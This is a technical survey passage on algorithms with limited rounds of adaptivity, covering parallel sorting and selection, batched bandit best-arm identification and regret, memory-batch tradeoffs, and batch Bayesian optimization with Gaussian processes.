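*Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) gives Alon and Azar's lower bound as order $n^{1+1/r}(\log n)^{1/r}$. For two or more rounds, the two bounds therefore differ only in logarithmic factors and constants.

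The power of n in the lower bound comes from an opponent whose answers in the first round reveal little. If that round compares each item with at most d others, the opponent can split the items into d + 1 classes so that no two items in the same class are compared. She then ranks the classes and answers according to that ranking. Her answers reveal nothing about the order within a class, so the experimenter has to sort every class from scratch in the one remaining round, which takes about $n^2/(2d)$ comparisons. The first round took up to $nd/2$, and the sum is smallest when d is about $\sqrt{n}$, which gives a total of about $n^{3/2}$. The extra logarithm in Alon and Azar's bound means that an opponent can leave more pairs undecided than this ranking does.

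The table gives total comparisons for a million items. For two and three rounds, the full-order column shows the average with random pivots. The formula columns use natural logarithms and leave out constant factors, so they show growth but can't be used as actual counts.

| Rounds | Maximum, by groups | Full order | Alon and Azar's formula (lower) | Bollobás's formula (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
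| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | – | – |
| 2 | 99.5 million | 2.0 billion | 3.7 billion | 8.5 billion |
| 3 | 9.7 million | 370 million | 240 million | 1.7 billion |
| Fully adaptive | 999,999 | about 20 million | – | – |

The pivot method can use fewer comparisons than Alon and Azar's formula gives, because the formula omits a constant and their bound covers only deterministic methods. Brânzei and colleagues credit Alon, Azar and Vishkin with a randomized method that sorts with order $n^{1+1/r}$ comparisons, without the logarithm.

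With two rounds, each task takes about 100 times as many comparisons as its adaptive minimum. With three, finding the maximum takes about 10 times its minimum, or 2.5 times with random choices, while sorting still takes about 18 times. The gap between the two tasks is much wider when each round is limited to a million comparisons. Finding the maximum then takes four rounds, but sorting takes at least 19, because sorting a million items requires at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case.

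### Why the maximum gets cheaper faster

In finding the maximum, a single loss rules an item out. Each round therefore leaves fewer items, so the same total number of comparisons allows more per item, which is why the group size squares. In sorting, all million items still need exact positions after the first round, so the number of comparisons per item stays the same, and each round narrows an item's possible positions by about the same factor.

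Sorting therefore behaves like n simultaneous searches for a threshold, each taking on the order of $n^{1/r}$ queries, as in the search for the faulty version. The match is closest when each query directly tests whether an item's rank is at most some number. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a deterministic method needs at least $\frac{r}{2e}\,n^{1+1/r} - rn$ such queries to sort n items.

*The Average Complexity of Deterministic and Randomized Parallel Comparison Sorting Algorithms* shows that sorting n items with p comparisons per round, where p is at least n, takes on the order of $\log n/\log(1+p/n)$ rounds. This holds even on average and with random choices. The formula for searching an ordered list is nearly the same, but with the number of tests per round in place of p/n, the number of comparisons per item in each round.

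Sorting can take few comparisons if much of the order is already known. Merging two sorted lists of n items in r rounds takes order $n^{1+1/(2^r-1)}$ comparisons, the same as finding the maximum. In the two-round method that Gasarch and colleagues describe, the experimenter divides each list into groups of $n^{1/3}$ items and first compares the first item of every group in one list with the first item of every group in the other. Because both lists are sorted, the number of pairs of groups left undecided is only proportional to the number of groups. Each round takes order $n^{4/3}$ comparisons.

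### Ranking only the top k

A recommendation list or a tournament often needs an exact order only at the top. Finding the best $k$ of $n$ items without ordering them takes on the order of $n^2$ comparisons in one round, $n^{4/3}$ in two, and close to $n$ in three. Braverman and colleagues ask how many more comparisons it takes to sort those $k$ items.

Selecting the top k first and sorting them afterwards would use up rounds, and with only two rounds the selection alone would cost order $n^2$. Pivots let the experimenter do both jobs together. She compares α random pivots with every item, which takes about αn comparisons and shows which gaps contain the top k. In the second round she sorts only those gaps. A gap holds about n/α items, so this takes order $kn/\alpha + n^2/\alpha^2$. Setting α to the larger of $\sqrt{k}$ and $n^{1/3}$ gives a total of order

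$$n\sqrt{k} + n^{4/3},$$

which Braverman and colleagues prove is the best possible. The second term is the larger one until k reaches $n^{2/3}$. Ranking the best 10,000 of a million items in two rounds therefore costs the same, up to a constant factor, as finding the single best one.

For three or more rounds, the paper gives $n^{2/r}k^{(r-1)/r} + n$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. In three rounds, putting the top k items in order adds little to the number of comparisons for k up to $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000 out of a million. Larger k requires more comparisons because the experimenter doesn't know at the start which items are in the top k. On average, at most a fraction of order $k^2/n^2$ of the first-round comparisons involve two top-k items. For k = 1,000 out of a million, that is about one in a million, so the first round does almost nothing to sort them. If each comparison has a one-in-three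 chance of being wrong, the number of comparisons needed in one or two rounds rises by a factor of order log k.

### Ranking t items at once

Some experiments can rank several items together. Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn (2024), in *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators*, give the example of a conference committee whose members each put t papers in order, assuming that a true order exists and every member reports it correctly. One member settles t(t − 1)/2 pairs, and a single round has to settle all of them, so it needs at least

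$$\binom{n}{2} \Big/ \binom{t}{2}$$

members. For 625 papers and 25 papers per member, that is 650 members. Doubling t cuts the number to about a quarter.

The bound is reached exactly only if no two members share more than one paper. Gelles and colleagues arrange the papers as points on a 25 by 25 grid and give each member the papers on one line, with lines defined by an arithmetic in which any two points lie on exactly one line. Such a grid exists whenever n = t² and t is a power of a prime. For other numbers, the organizer can split the papers into blocks of t/2 and give each pair of blocks to a different member, which takes at most three times the bound.

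With a second round, random pivots reduce the number of rankings to order $\max(n^{3/2}/t^2,\ n/t)$. For the 625 papers, this is a constant multiple of 25 instead of 650. When n = t², even a fully adaptive method needs order t rankings, so more rounds could save only a constant factor.

### Comparisons that an adversary can falsify

All these methods rely on inference, which becomes risky when close comparisons are unreliable, as when judges compare job applicants of similar ability. In the model Trevisan studies, a comparison is correct if the two values differ by more than 1. Otherwise an adversary chooses the answer and can take all earlier queries into account. An ordering has error k if no two items in the wrong order differ by more than k.

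Comparing all pairs in one round and ranking items by their number of wins gives an error of at most 2. An item that exceeds another by more than 2 beats that item and everything that item could beat, so it has more wins. No method can guarantee a smaller error. With values 0, 1 and 2, the adversary can let 0 beat 1 and 1 beat 2, while 2 truthfully beats 0, so the three items look alike.

Trevisan's deterministic method for d rounds takes $d\,n^{1+O(1/d)}$ comparisons, but each round can add 2 to the error, up to 2d in total. The constant hidden in the exponent is large. A version with a smaller constant takes $d\,n^{1+2/\sqrt{d}}$ comparisons, which is no better than comparing all pairs until d reaches 5. For a million items and 16 rounds, its bounds are 16 billion comparisons and an error of 32, so it is far from practical. Trevisan's randomized method uses order log n rounds and order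 $n\log^2 n$ comparisons, and keeps the error to at most 4 with high probability.

An item of a given rank can be selected in $d + O(\log d)$ rounds with an error that does not grow with d, though the error bound Trevisan gives is 202. The error is much smaller for the maximum. Trevisan reports that Gopi and colleagues find an item within 3 of the true maximum, with probability 0.9, using order $d\,n^{1+1/(2^d-1)}$ comparisons in d rounds. For a fixed number of rounds, the number of comparisons grows at the same order as it does when comparisons are perfect.

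## Finding the best option from noisy measurements in a few batches

When results are noisy, an experimenter has to repeat her measurements, and rounds matter because she can use early results to decide which options to measure more. Suppose she has n options, such as drug candidates or web page designs, and each trial of an option succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. This is the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a row of slot machines with different payout rates. The *gap* Δ is the difference between the success rates of the best and second-best options.

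If the experimenter tries an option t times, its observed success rate is too high by Δ/2 or more with probability at most $e^{-t\Delta^2/2}$. The same bound applies to its being too low by Δ/2 or more. With a gap of Δ = 0.1, 600 trials reduce the bound to 5%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed to reach the same bound.

A single round takes many more trials, because the best option must look better than all n − 1 others at once. Among a million options, a few will have very lucky runs, and ruling those out takes about $(2/\Delta^2)\ln n$ trials per option, plus an amount that depends on the risk of error she accepts. The total is of order $(n/\Delta^2)\ln n$. With full adaptivity she needs only order $n/\Delta^2$, so using one round multiplies the number of trials by a factor of ln n, which is 13.8 for a million options.

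### Elimination and successive halving

Elimination removes this factor. The experimenter measures all the options, drops those that score worst, and measures the rest more often. If she drops half of them, the best option only has to score in the top half, so it can survive even if a few worse options beat it by luck. A fixed multiple of $1/\Delta^2$ trials per option makes its survival likely.

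Each later round needs more trials per option, because the risks of losing the best option add up over the rounds and have to shrink. Adding the same number of trials per option each time is enough, since each addition divides the risk by a constant. The total is then proportional to

$$n\left(1 + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{8} + \cdots\right) = 4n.$$

The number of options falls faster than the number of trials per option rises, so the logarithm disappears from the total number of trials. But this takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, or 20 for a million options.

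*Successive halving* starts from a fixed budget instead. It gives every round the same number of trials and divides them equally among the remaining options. With 32 options and 100,000 trials, there are five rounds of 20,000. Each option gets 625 trials in the first round, and each remaining option gets 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 in the next four. A laboratory that can run 5,000 trials at a time needs four batches for each round, or 20 in all. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) describes a variant that can make the same choice with 20 such batches as the original makes when it runs the 100,000 trials one at a time.

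*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) credits the halving method to Karnin and colleagues. The paper shows that it also works when an option's results don't come from a fixed distribution, and uses it to choose the settings of a machine-learning system.

### The iterated-logarithm law

Halving is much slower than it needs to be. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, drop options at an accelerating rate. Leaving out the extra trials that set the risk of error, their two-round version works like this:

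1. The experimenter tries every option about $(2/\Delta^2)\ln\ln n$ times. A worse option then has a chance of about 1 in ln n of looking much better than it is.
2. She keeps the n/ln n options with the highest observed success rates, about 72,000 out of a million.
3. She tries each survivor about $(2/\Delta^2)\ln n$ times, enough for a final decision. Because only n/ln n options remain, this round takes only order $n/\Delta^2$ trials.

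The first round now costs the most, with a factor of ln ln n instead of ln n. With a third round, she can start with ln ln ln n in place of ln ln n, keep n/ln ln n options, and continue with the two-round method. In general, r rounds find the best option with probability at least 1 − δ using order

$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln^{(r)} n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

trials, where $\ln^{(r)}$ is the logarithm applied r times and counts as 1 once it would fall below 1. For a million options it is 13.8 with one round, 2.6 with two and 1 with three. Finding the best k options only changes ln(1/δ) to ln(k/δ).

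The iterated logarithm stops falling after about log* n rounds. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that five rounds are enough for any realistic number of options. Halving the options each round would take 16 rounds for 65,536 options.

They also prove that any method using only order $n/\Delta^2$ trials needs at least order $\log^* n$ rounds. Suppose one option, chosen at random, has success rate $p + \Delta$ and all the others have $p$. A trial in the first round provides at most order $\Delta^2/n$ units of information about which option is special, because it probably tests one of the others. Identifying one option among $n$ takes $\ln n$ units, so a single round needs order $(n/\Delta^2)\ln n$ trials.

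Suppose the first of two rounds uses only a small fraction ε of $(n/\Delta^2)\ln\ln n$ trials. About $n/(\ln n)^{\varepsilon}$ options then remain plausible. The last round has to search all of them without further feedback, which takes about $(n/\Delta^2)(\ln n)^{1-\varepsilon}$ trials, more than the experimenter hoped to use in total. Repeating the argument gives a lower bound of order $\frac{n}{r^4\Delta^2}\ln^{(r)} n$ for r rounds.

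For problems of ordinary size, though, the constants matter more than the last logarithm. For a million options, a gap of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, the trials that Agarwal and colleagues prescribe total 3.8 billion with one round, 1.8 billion with two and 1.9 billion with three. A second round therefore cuts the number of trials by about half, but further rounds of this method don't reduce it any more. A third round doesn't help because the trials that keep the risk of error low already outnumber those that the logarithm adds. The three-round plan also leaves 380,000 options to measure again after the first round, compared with 72,000 in the two-round plan.

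The same method can rank items using noisy comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues give each item a score equal to its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Comparing an item with a random opponent then counts as one trial of that item, and the same number of rounds is enough to find the top k items.

### When the gap is unknown

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the experimenter knows a lower limit on the gap Δ, which she needs to choose the size of the first batch. If she plans for a gap of 0.1 and it is really 0.01, she runs a hundredth of the trials she needs. With the reverse mistake, she runs a hundred times as many as she needs.

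She can instead start with a large guess for the gap and halve it after every inconclusive batch, which quadruples the number of trials each time. Together, the earlier batches use only about a third as many trials as the last one, but each takes up a round. If the gap could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.001, she may need eight guesses.

Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, show that this number of rounds is almost unavoidable. They measure a problem's difficulty by a number T*, defined so that reaching a risk of error δ takes at least about T* ln(1/δ) trials. If the experimenter knows T* in advance, their method needs at most five batches. If she knows only that it is at least some $T_{\min}$, the method needs on the order of $\ln(T^*/T_{\min})$ batches. Any method that uses about as many trials as an adaptive one at every level of difficulty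 needs nearly as many batches. The proof uses a series of problems, each harder than the one before by a constant factor. A batch small enough for one problem gives little information about the next, so each step adds a batch.

Tuynman and Degenne explain that a method by Jin and colleagues, which always finishes in three batches, does not contradict this because the method controls the number of trials only in the limit where δ goes to zero. In that limit, the final, confirming batch is so large that a large early batch for estimating the gap adds relatively few trials to the total.

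Successive halving does not take Δ as an input, but its budget must be large enough for the actual gap. An experimenter who doesn't know how much is enough can double the budget and start again, which also adds rounds.

### Regret over many trials

So far only the final choice has mattered, but in a clinical trial or on a website, every use of a worse option also loses reward. *Regret* is the total reward lost over T trials by not always using the best option. A fully adaptive experimenter can keep regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ whatever the gap Δ, ignoring the number of options and logarithmic factors here and in the formulas that follow. Telling two options apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials and loses about Δ on each, for a total of about 1/Δ, which is at most $\sqrt{T}$ if Δ is at least $1/\sqrt{T}$. If Δ is smaller, she may never tell them apart, but she loses at most ΔT, which is less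 than $\sqrt{T}$.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao et al., 2019) works out the best batch lengths for a method that tries all remaining options equally often within a batch and then drops those that are clearly worse. Suppose the batches end after $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_M = T$ trials. After $t$ trials, the experimenter can rule out only options that are worse than the best one by more than about $1/\sqrt{t}$ per trial. In batch $m + 1$ she may therefore still be using an option that loses $1/\sqrt{t_m}$ per trial, and she may lose up to about $t_{m+1}/\sqrt{t_m}$ in total over that batch. In the first batch she has no data and may lose $t_1$.

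Lengthening a batch raises the possible loss in that batch and lowers it in the next. The best plan makes all the losses equal to some number a:

$$t_1 = a, \qquad t_{m+1} = a\sqrt{t_m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_m = a^{\,2-2^{1-m}}.$$

Setting $t_M = T$ gives a regret of about

$$a = T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

For a million trials, the formulas give these plans:

| Batches | Trials completed at the end of each batch | Regret |
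|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1,600 |
| Fully adaptive | – | 1,000 |

Gao and colleagues prove that no plan can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, even if the experimenter chooses each batch's length after seeing earlier results. In their simulations, four batches came close to the fully adaptive method.

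With M batches and T trials, the regret exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ by a factor of $T^{1/(2^{M+1}-2)}$. Each extra batch roughly halves the exponent, so on the order of log log T batches reduce the factor to a constant. The factor is 2.7 for three batches and a million trials, and 2.5 for four batches and a trillion trials. The exponent for finding a maximum with exact comparisons shrinks in the same way.

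#### Guarantees that depend on the gap

A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is poor when the gap $\Delta$ is large, because a fully adaptive experimenter loses only order $(\log T)/\Delta$. Matching that takes many more batches. For example, a few dozen trials would usually tell apart two options with a gap of 0.5, but the four-batch plan still splits its first 1,600 trials between them, which adds about 400 to the regret.

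The hardest gap for batch m + 1 is about $1/\sqrt{t_m}$, just too small to notice in the first $t_m$ trials. The loss in that batch is up to $\Delta\, t_{m+1}$. Compared with the unavoidable loss of about 1/Δ, this is larger by a factor of

$$\Delta^2\, t_{m+1} = \frac{t_{m+1}}{t_m}.$$

To keep this factor small for every gap, each batch can end at no more than a fixed multiple b of the trial count at the end of the previous batch. With M batches, b is $T^{1/M}$, so the regret is about $T^{1/M}/\Delta$, ignoring logarithms. For a million trials, b is about 32 with four batches and 2 with twenty. Keeping b constant as T grows takes order log T batches. The worst-case plan needs only order log log T because it allows the same loss for every gap, so its first batch can contain more than $\sqrt{T}$ trials.

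#### Batches that someone else chooses

Experimenters often cannot choose when results arrive. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a clinical trial that releases its data at irregular review dates. The paper's bound depends on α, which is larger for worse schedules. It is the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of measurements before it, with the first batch counted at its full length. With N options and T measurements, the worst-case regret is at most about $\sqrt{\alpha T N}$, and some schedules cause that much. If no batch is much longer than everything before it, the regret stays close to that of a fully adaptive method.

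The bound is loose for other schedules. With batches of 10,000 and 990,000 and a fixed number of options, α is 10,000 and the bound is of order 100,000. The two-batch plan in the table has a regret of about 10,000.

Qiao and Wu prove that, for gap-dependent guarantees, regret grows by a factor of at most order $\alpha^2$, and by at least $\alpha^{3/2}$ in some cases.

All of this relies on success rates that stay fixed. Qiao and Wu also consider rewards that an adversary can change from one trial to the next. The worst-case regret is then at least of order

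$$\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \cdots + b_M^2},$$

where the b's are the batch lengths. Equal batches make this as small as possible, at $T/\sqrt{M}$. For a million trials that is 500,000 with four batches and still 10,000 with ten thousand. A few batches are nearly useless here, because what the experimenter learned in one batch may no longer hold in the next.

### Few batches need more memory

The few-batch plans assume that the experimenter keeps a record for every option still in contention, but a fully adaptive experimenter needs hardly any records. Assadi and Wang (2020), in *Exploration with Limited Memory*, find the best of n options with order $n/\Delta^2$ trials while storing only one option, the "king", besides the newcomer under test, provided that Δ is known. The experimenter compares each newcomer with the king repeatedly, stopping as soon as the king has the higher observed success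 rate. The king also has a budget of trials that grows with each newcomer and shrinks with each trial. If the budget runs out, the newcomer becomes king. This procedure needs frequent feedback because the result of each comparison determines whether another follows.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* that an algorithm with near-optimal regret cannot use both few batches and little memory. With K options and W bits of memory, it needs at least order K/W batches when T is large enough. With only order log T bits, the number of batches therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the number of options.

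The proof uses a problem where half of the options succeed half the time and the rest never succeed. The experimenter has to avoid the bad options, since each trial of one loses half a success on average. She also can't settle on a single good option, because any of the others might be slightly better. She therefore has to try each good option about T/K times (up to logarithmic factors) with reasonable probability. A list of the options she tried often then contains order K bits of information about which ones are good. What she does in a batch can depend only on the W bits she carried into it, so B batches can use at most order BW bits. BW must therefore be at least of order K.

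Huang and colleagues also give a method that nearly reaches this limit. It keeps the best option found so far and compares it with blocks of about W/log T challengers, so more memory allows larger blocks and fewer batches. The limit rarely matters for a laboratory, because storing a 20-bit average for each of 1,000 options takes only 2.5 kilobytes. Huang and colleagues have in mind advertising and recommendation systems, where the number of options can be very large and fast memory is expensive.

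The tradeoff changes when the options are points in a continuous space and nearby points have similar success rates. *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits* (Lyu and Huang, 2026) studies this case in d dimensions, where the best possible regret is about $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. Reaching it takes at least order log log T batches, and $(B-1)W$ must also be at least about $T^{d/(d+2)}$. For a million trials, that minimum is about 100 in one dimension and 1,000 in two, ignoring constants and logarithms.

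Lyu and Huang find that an experimenter with a single bit of memory has regret of order T if the batch lengths are fixed in advance, so she may lose a constant fraction of the possible reward however many batches she has. If she can choose each length at the start of the batch, the regret falls to about $T\,B^{-1/(d+2)}$. This is because she can record what she has just learned by making a batch longer or shorter, and later recover it from the trial number and the batch number.

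### Measurements that combine several settings

An experiment can also change several settings at once and return one noisy total. *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration* (Peng and Yang, 2026) considers K settings, each with a baseline and m alternatives, where at most s of the settings have any effect. One measurement can change up to b settings, and it returns the sum of their effects plus noise. The experimenter wants to choose an option for every setting so that the total effect is within ε of the best possible.

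Testing several changes together reduces the number of measurements but can hide effects. If one change adds 1 and another subtracts 1, the combined test shows no effect. Measuring one against the other shows a difference of 2, so an experimenter who gets feedback can follow up on changes that her earlier measurements could not separate.

For $K = s^2$, b no larger than s and m between two fixed powers of s, Peng and Yang find that the best method with B batches takes order

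$$\frac{Km}{b}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot U_B$$

measurements, where σ describes the size of the noise and $\sigma s$ is at least ε. With one batch, $U_B$ is 1 + ln s. Each extra batch replaces it by its logarithm, until it reaches 1. For s = 64, the factor is 5.2 with one batch, 1.6 with two and 1 with three. It cannot fall below ln(1/δ)/s, so extra batches help less when the experimenter demands a very small risk of error δ.

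Being able to stop early doesn't help much. Peng and Yang prove that an experimenter who follows a fixed order of measurements but can stop at any time still incurs the one-batch factor. The reduction in measurements comes from using results to choose what to measure next.

Peng and Yang also compared two and four batches in 1,200 simulated problems with s = 64, using the same budget of 262,144 measurements and the same analysis. Four batches succeeded in 1,070 problems and two batches in 779. In 320 problems only the four-batch plan succeeded, and in 29 only the two-batch plan did. The analysis can matter more than the number of batches. In a separate test with a small budget, analyzing the same measurements differently raised the number of successes from 6 to 214 out of 256.

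## Batch Bayesian optimization

The bandit methods above assume that a trial of one option gives no information about the others. But many experiments have settings that vary continuously, such as temperature or dose, and a result at 60 °C is also evidence about 61 °C. In *Bayesian optimization*, the experimenter fits a statistical model to her results so far and uses its predictions to choose the next experiment. She can also use the model to estimate how much the experiments already under way will reduce her uncertainty, which lets her plan a batch at once.

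### Predicting an unknown function

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* k(x, x′) describes how closely the results at two settings x and x′ vary together. With the *squared exponential* kernel, the correlation between settings a distance d apart is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can change. After some measurements with results y, written as differences from the expected average, the prediction at x has mean and variance

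$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^T(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^T(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Here **K** holds the kernel values between the measured settings, **k** holds those between x and the measured settings, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the results, and the variance is smallest near settings already measured.

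Suppose a chemist can run a reaction at every 10 °C step from 0 to 100 °C. She expects a yield of 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and assumes a length-scale of 10 degrees and negligible measurement error. Her first reaction, at 50 °C, yields 60%. The model then predicts 52.1% at 60 °C, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points, and 42.7% at 70 °C, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

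A common rule is to run the experiment with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of two, the score is 68.0 at 40 and 60 °C, 62.5 at 30 and 70 °C, and close to 60 everywhere else, so the chemist would try 40 or 60 °C next. A setting can score well because the predicted result is good or because the prediction is very uncertain.

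### Planning a batch without its results

The results **y** appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the first reaction had yielded 20% instead of 60%, the prediction at 60 °C would be 27.9%, but its standard deviation would still be 8.0 points. Before running a batch, the chemist can therefore calculate how uncertain she will be afterward.

Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use this fact to fill in pending results with predictions. For a batch of three, the chemist would proceed as follows:

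1. She picks 60 °C, which ties with 40 °C for the highest score.
2. She pretends that the reaction at 60 °C has given exactly its predicted yield. This leaves every predicted mean unchanged but reduces the uncertainty nearby. The score at 70 °C falls from 62.5 to 57.5, while the score at 40 °C falls only to 66.9, so she picks 40 °C.
3. She fills in that result too. The highest remaining score is 60.0, at 10 and 90 °C, so her third reaction goes to one of these unexplored temperatures.

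If she had used the original scores throughout, she would have picked 60 °C three times. Forbidding repeats would have given her 40 °C, 60 °C and a temperature next to one of them. Desautels and colleagues tested both shortcuts, and both performed poorly.

There are other ways to spread out a batch. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes choosing each member after conditioning on imagined outcomes for the earlier ones. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes lowering the scores around settings already in the batch.

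### The price of pretending

Filling in results makes the model overconfident. After step 2, it gives a standard deviation of 7.4 points at 40 °C, although the correct figure is still 8.0 because no new result has arrived. The error grows with the batch size, so the experimenter has to widen her confidence intervals to compensate.

The necessary widening depends on the *information gain*, the amount by which a set of measurements reduces uncertainty about the whole function. For measurements at a set A of settings, it is

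$$I_A = \tfrac12 \ln\det(\mathbf{I}+\sigma^{-2}\mathbf{K}_A).$$

If the noise variance equals the initial variance of the function, one measurement provides 0.35 units of information. Ten measurements at unrelated settings provide 3.5 units, but ten at the same setting provide only 1.2, because each repeat adds less than the one before. The *maximum information gain* $\gamma_T$ is the most information that any T measurements can provide. It grows slowly with T for a smooth function, because a limited range has room for only a few settings whose results are nearly unrelated.

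Desautels and colleagues prove that pending measurements with information gain I can shrink a predicted standard deviation by a factor of at most $e^I$. Ten repeats at one setting reach this limit exactly, since their information gain is about 1.2 and they shrink the standard deviation there by a factor of √11, or about 3.3, which equals $e^I$. The experimenter can therefore widen her intervals by a factor of $e^C$, where C is the most information that the other B − 1 experiments in a batch of B could gain. The bound on her regret rises by the same factor. C usually grows at least as fast as log B, so this factor grows at least as fast as a power of B.

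An initial round removes the dependence on width. The experimenter picks the most uncertain settings one after another, without using any results, and measures them. If this round has $T_0$ measurements, the information gain from the next B − 1 is at most $\frac{B-1}{T_0}\gamma_{T_0}$. Because $\gamma_{T_0}$ grows more slowly than $T_0$, a long enough first round makes this gain as small as she likes. If B grows no faster than a power of log T, then for large T her regret after T experiments is at most a constant factor times the bound for running them one at a time.

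B machines therefore finish nearly B times sooner, up to that constant. In the search for a faulty version, p machines gave a speed-up of only about $\log_2(p+1)$. The difference arises largely because a noisy search uses most of its experiments to average out errors, and machines can share that work without needing each other's results.

The constant can be enormous, though. For the squared exponential kernel with d inputs, Desautels and colleagues give it as $e^{(2d/e)^d}$, which is 2.1 for one input, 8.7 for two, about 47,000 for three and more than $10^{32}$ for four. With four inputs the guarantee has no practical value, however well the method performs in a real experiment.

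### Measuring the most uncertain settings, then discarding

Filling in results works with batches of a fixed width, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of experiments. Li and Scarlett (2022), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, need far fewer rounds. Their method, *batch pure exploration*, keeps a list of settings that might still be the best and repeats four steps:

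1. The experimenter picks the setting on the list with the largest predicted variance, updates the variances as if she had measured it, and continues until the batch is full.
2. She runs the whole batch.
3. Using only this batch's results, she computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for every setting on the list.
4. She removes every setting whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, since another setting is almost certainly better.

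After $N$ such measurements, the uncertainty at every listed setting is at most of order $\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$, so no surviving setting can be much worse than the best. As in the bandit plan, later batches can be longer because a poor choice in them adds less regret. For 1,000 experiments, the four batches contain 32, 179, 424 and 365 experiments. For $T$ experiments, $\lceil\log_2\log_2 T\rceil + 1$ batches are enough to keep regret to order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma_T$ takes the place of the number of options in an ordinary bandit problem. For the usual kernels, even a fully adaptive method can't do much better.

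Ignoring earlier batches allows narrower confidence intervals. The formula Li and Scarlett use for these intervals is valid only when settings are chosen without regard to their results, as they are within each batch. Analyses that reuse all the data typically give the larger regret bound $\sqrt{T}\,\gamma_T$. In simulations, keeping the earlier batches gave about the same regret as discarding them.

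With a fixed number of batches B, regret is of order

$$T^{(1-\eta)/(1-\eta^B)},$$

again ignoring logarithms. For the squared exponential kernel η is ½, which gives the same powers of T as the ordinary bandit problem. The *Matérn* kernel describes rougher functions, with a smoothness parameter ν, and has η = ν/(2ν + d). The table gives the formula's values for a million experiments and ν = 5/2. It leaves out constants and logarithms, including powers of log T that increase with the number of inputs in the first column.

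| Batches | Squared exponential | Matérn, 3 inputs | Matérn, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 37,000 | 139,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 18,000 | 106,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 15,000 | 101,000 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 13,000 | 100,000 |

Harder problems have higher regret but need fewer batches to get close to their minimum regret. With ten inputs, two batches bring regret within 40% of the minimum, while in the smoothest case it is still ten times the minimum. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, explain that a harder problem needs larger batches before the experimenter can learn anything useful, so there is room for fewer of them.

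Ma and colleagues prove that choosing each batch's length after seeing earlier results barely helps in the worst case. Li and Scarlett's lower bound applied only to lengths fixed in advance. The bound for adaptive lengths is smaller only by a fixed power of B, and B never needs to exceed order log log T. The proof uses a function that is flat except for a small bump at an unknown location. Until the experimenter has enough data to detect the bump, her results look almost the same as those from a completely flat function, so she can't use them to decide when to end a batch.

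Li and Scarlett ran simulations with 1,000 noisy measurements on each of two functions with two inputs, using three, four or six batches. Fewer batches tended to give higher regret, but the difference was often small. A fully sequential method had the lowest regret in the main comparison. Batches of equal size did much worse than batches that grew over time, especially when there were few batches.

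### Starting an experiment whenever a machine is free

A laboratory that runs experiments in batches can't start the next batch until the slowest experiment finishes. Suppose ten machines run experiments whose durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of one day. The slowest of the ten then takes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 days on average, and the machines stand idle about two-thirds of the time. If the laboratory instead runs experiments *asynchronously*, each machine starts a new experiment as soon as it finishes the last one, and the experimenter updates the model after every result.

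But she makes each choice with slightly less information. In a batch of ten, she chooses the first experiment with no results pending and the tenth with nine pending. When she keeps ten machines running asynchronously, she makes every choice with nine pending. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2014), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove that the same regret bound covers both cases, because it depends only on the largest number of pending experiments. They also describe a method that allows few pending experiments where the model's predictions are uncertain and many where they are already good.

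*Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) improves the guarantee for *Thompson sampling*, in which the experimenter draws a random function from the model and runs the experiment at that function's peak. Different draws have different peaks, so pending experiments spread out without the experimenter filling in their missing results. With Q experiments pending, earlier analyses multiplied the regret bound by about $\sqrt{Q}$. Average regret falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T experiments, so offsetting that factor would take about Q times as many experiments, which would cancel the whole gain from running them in parallel.

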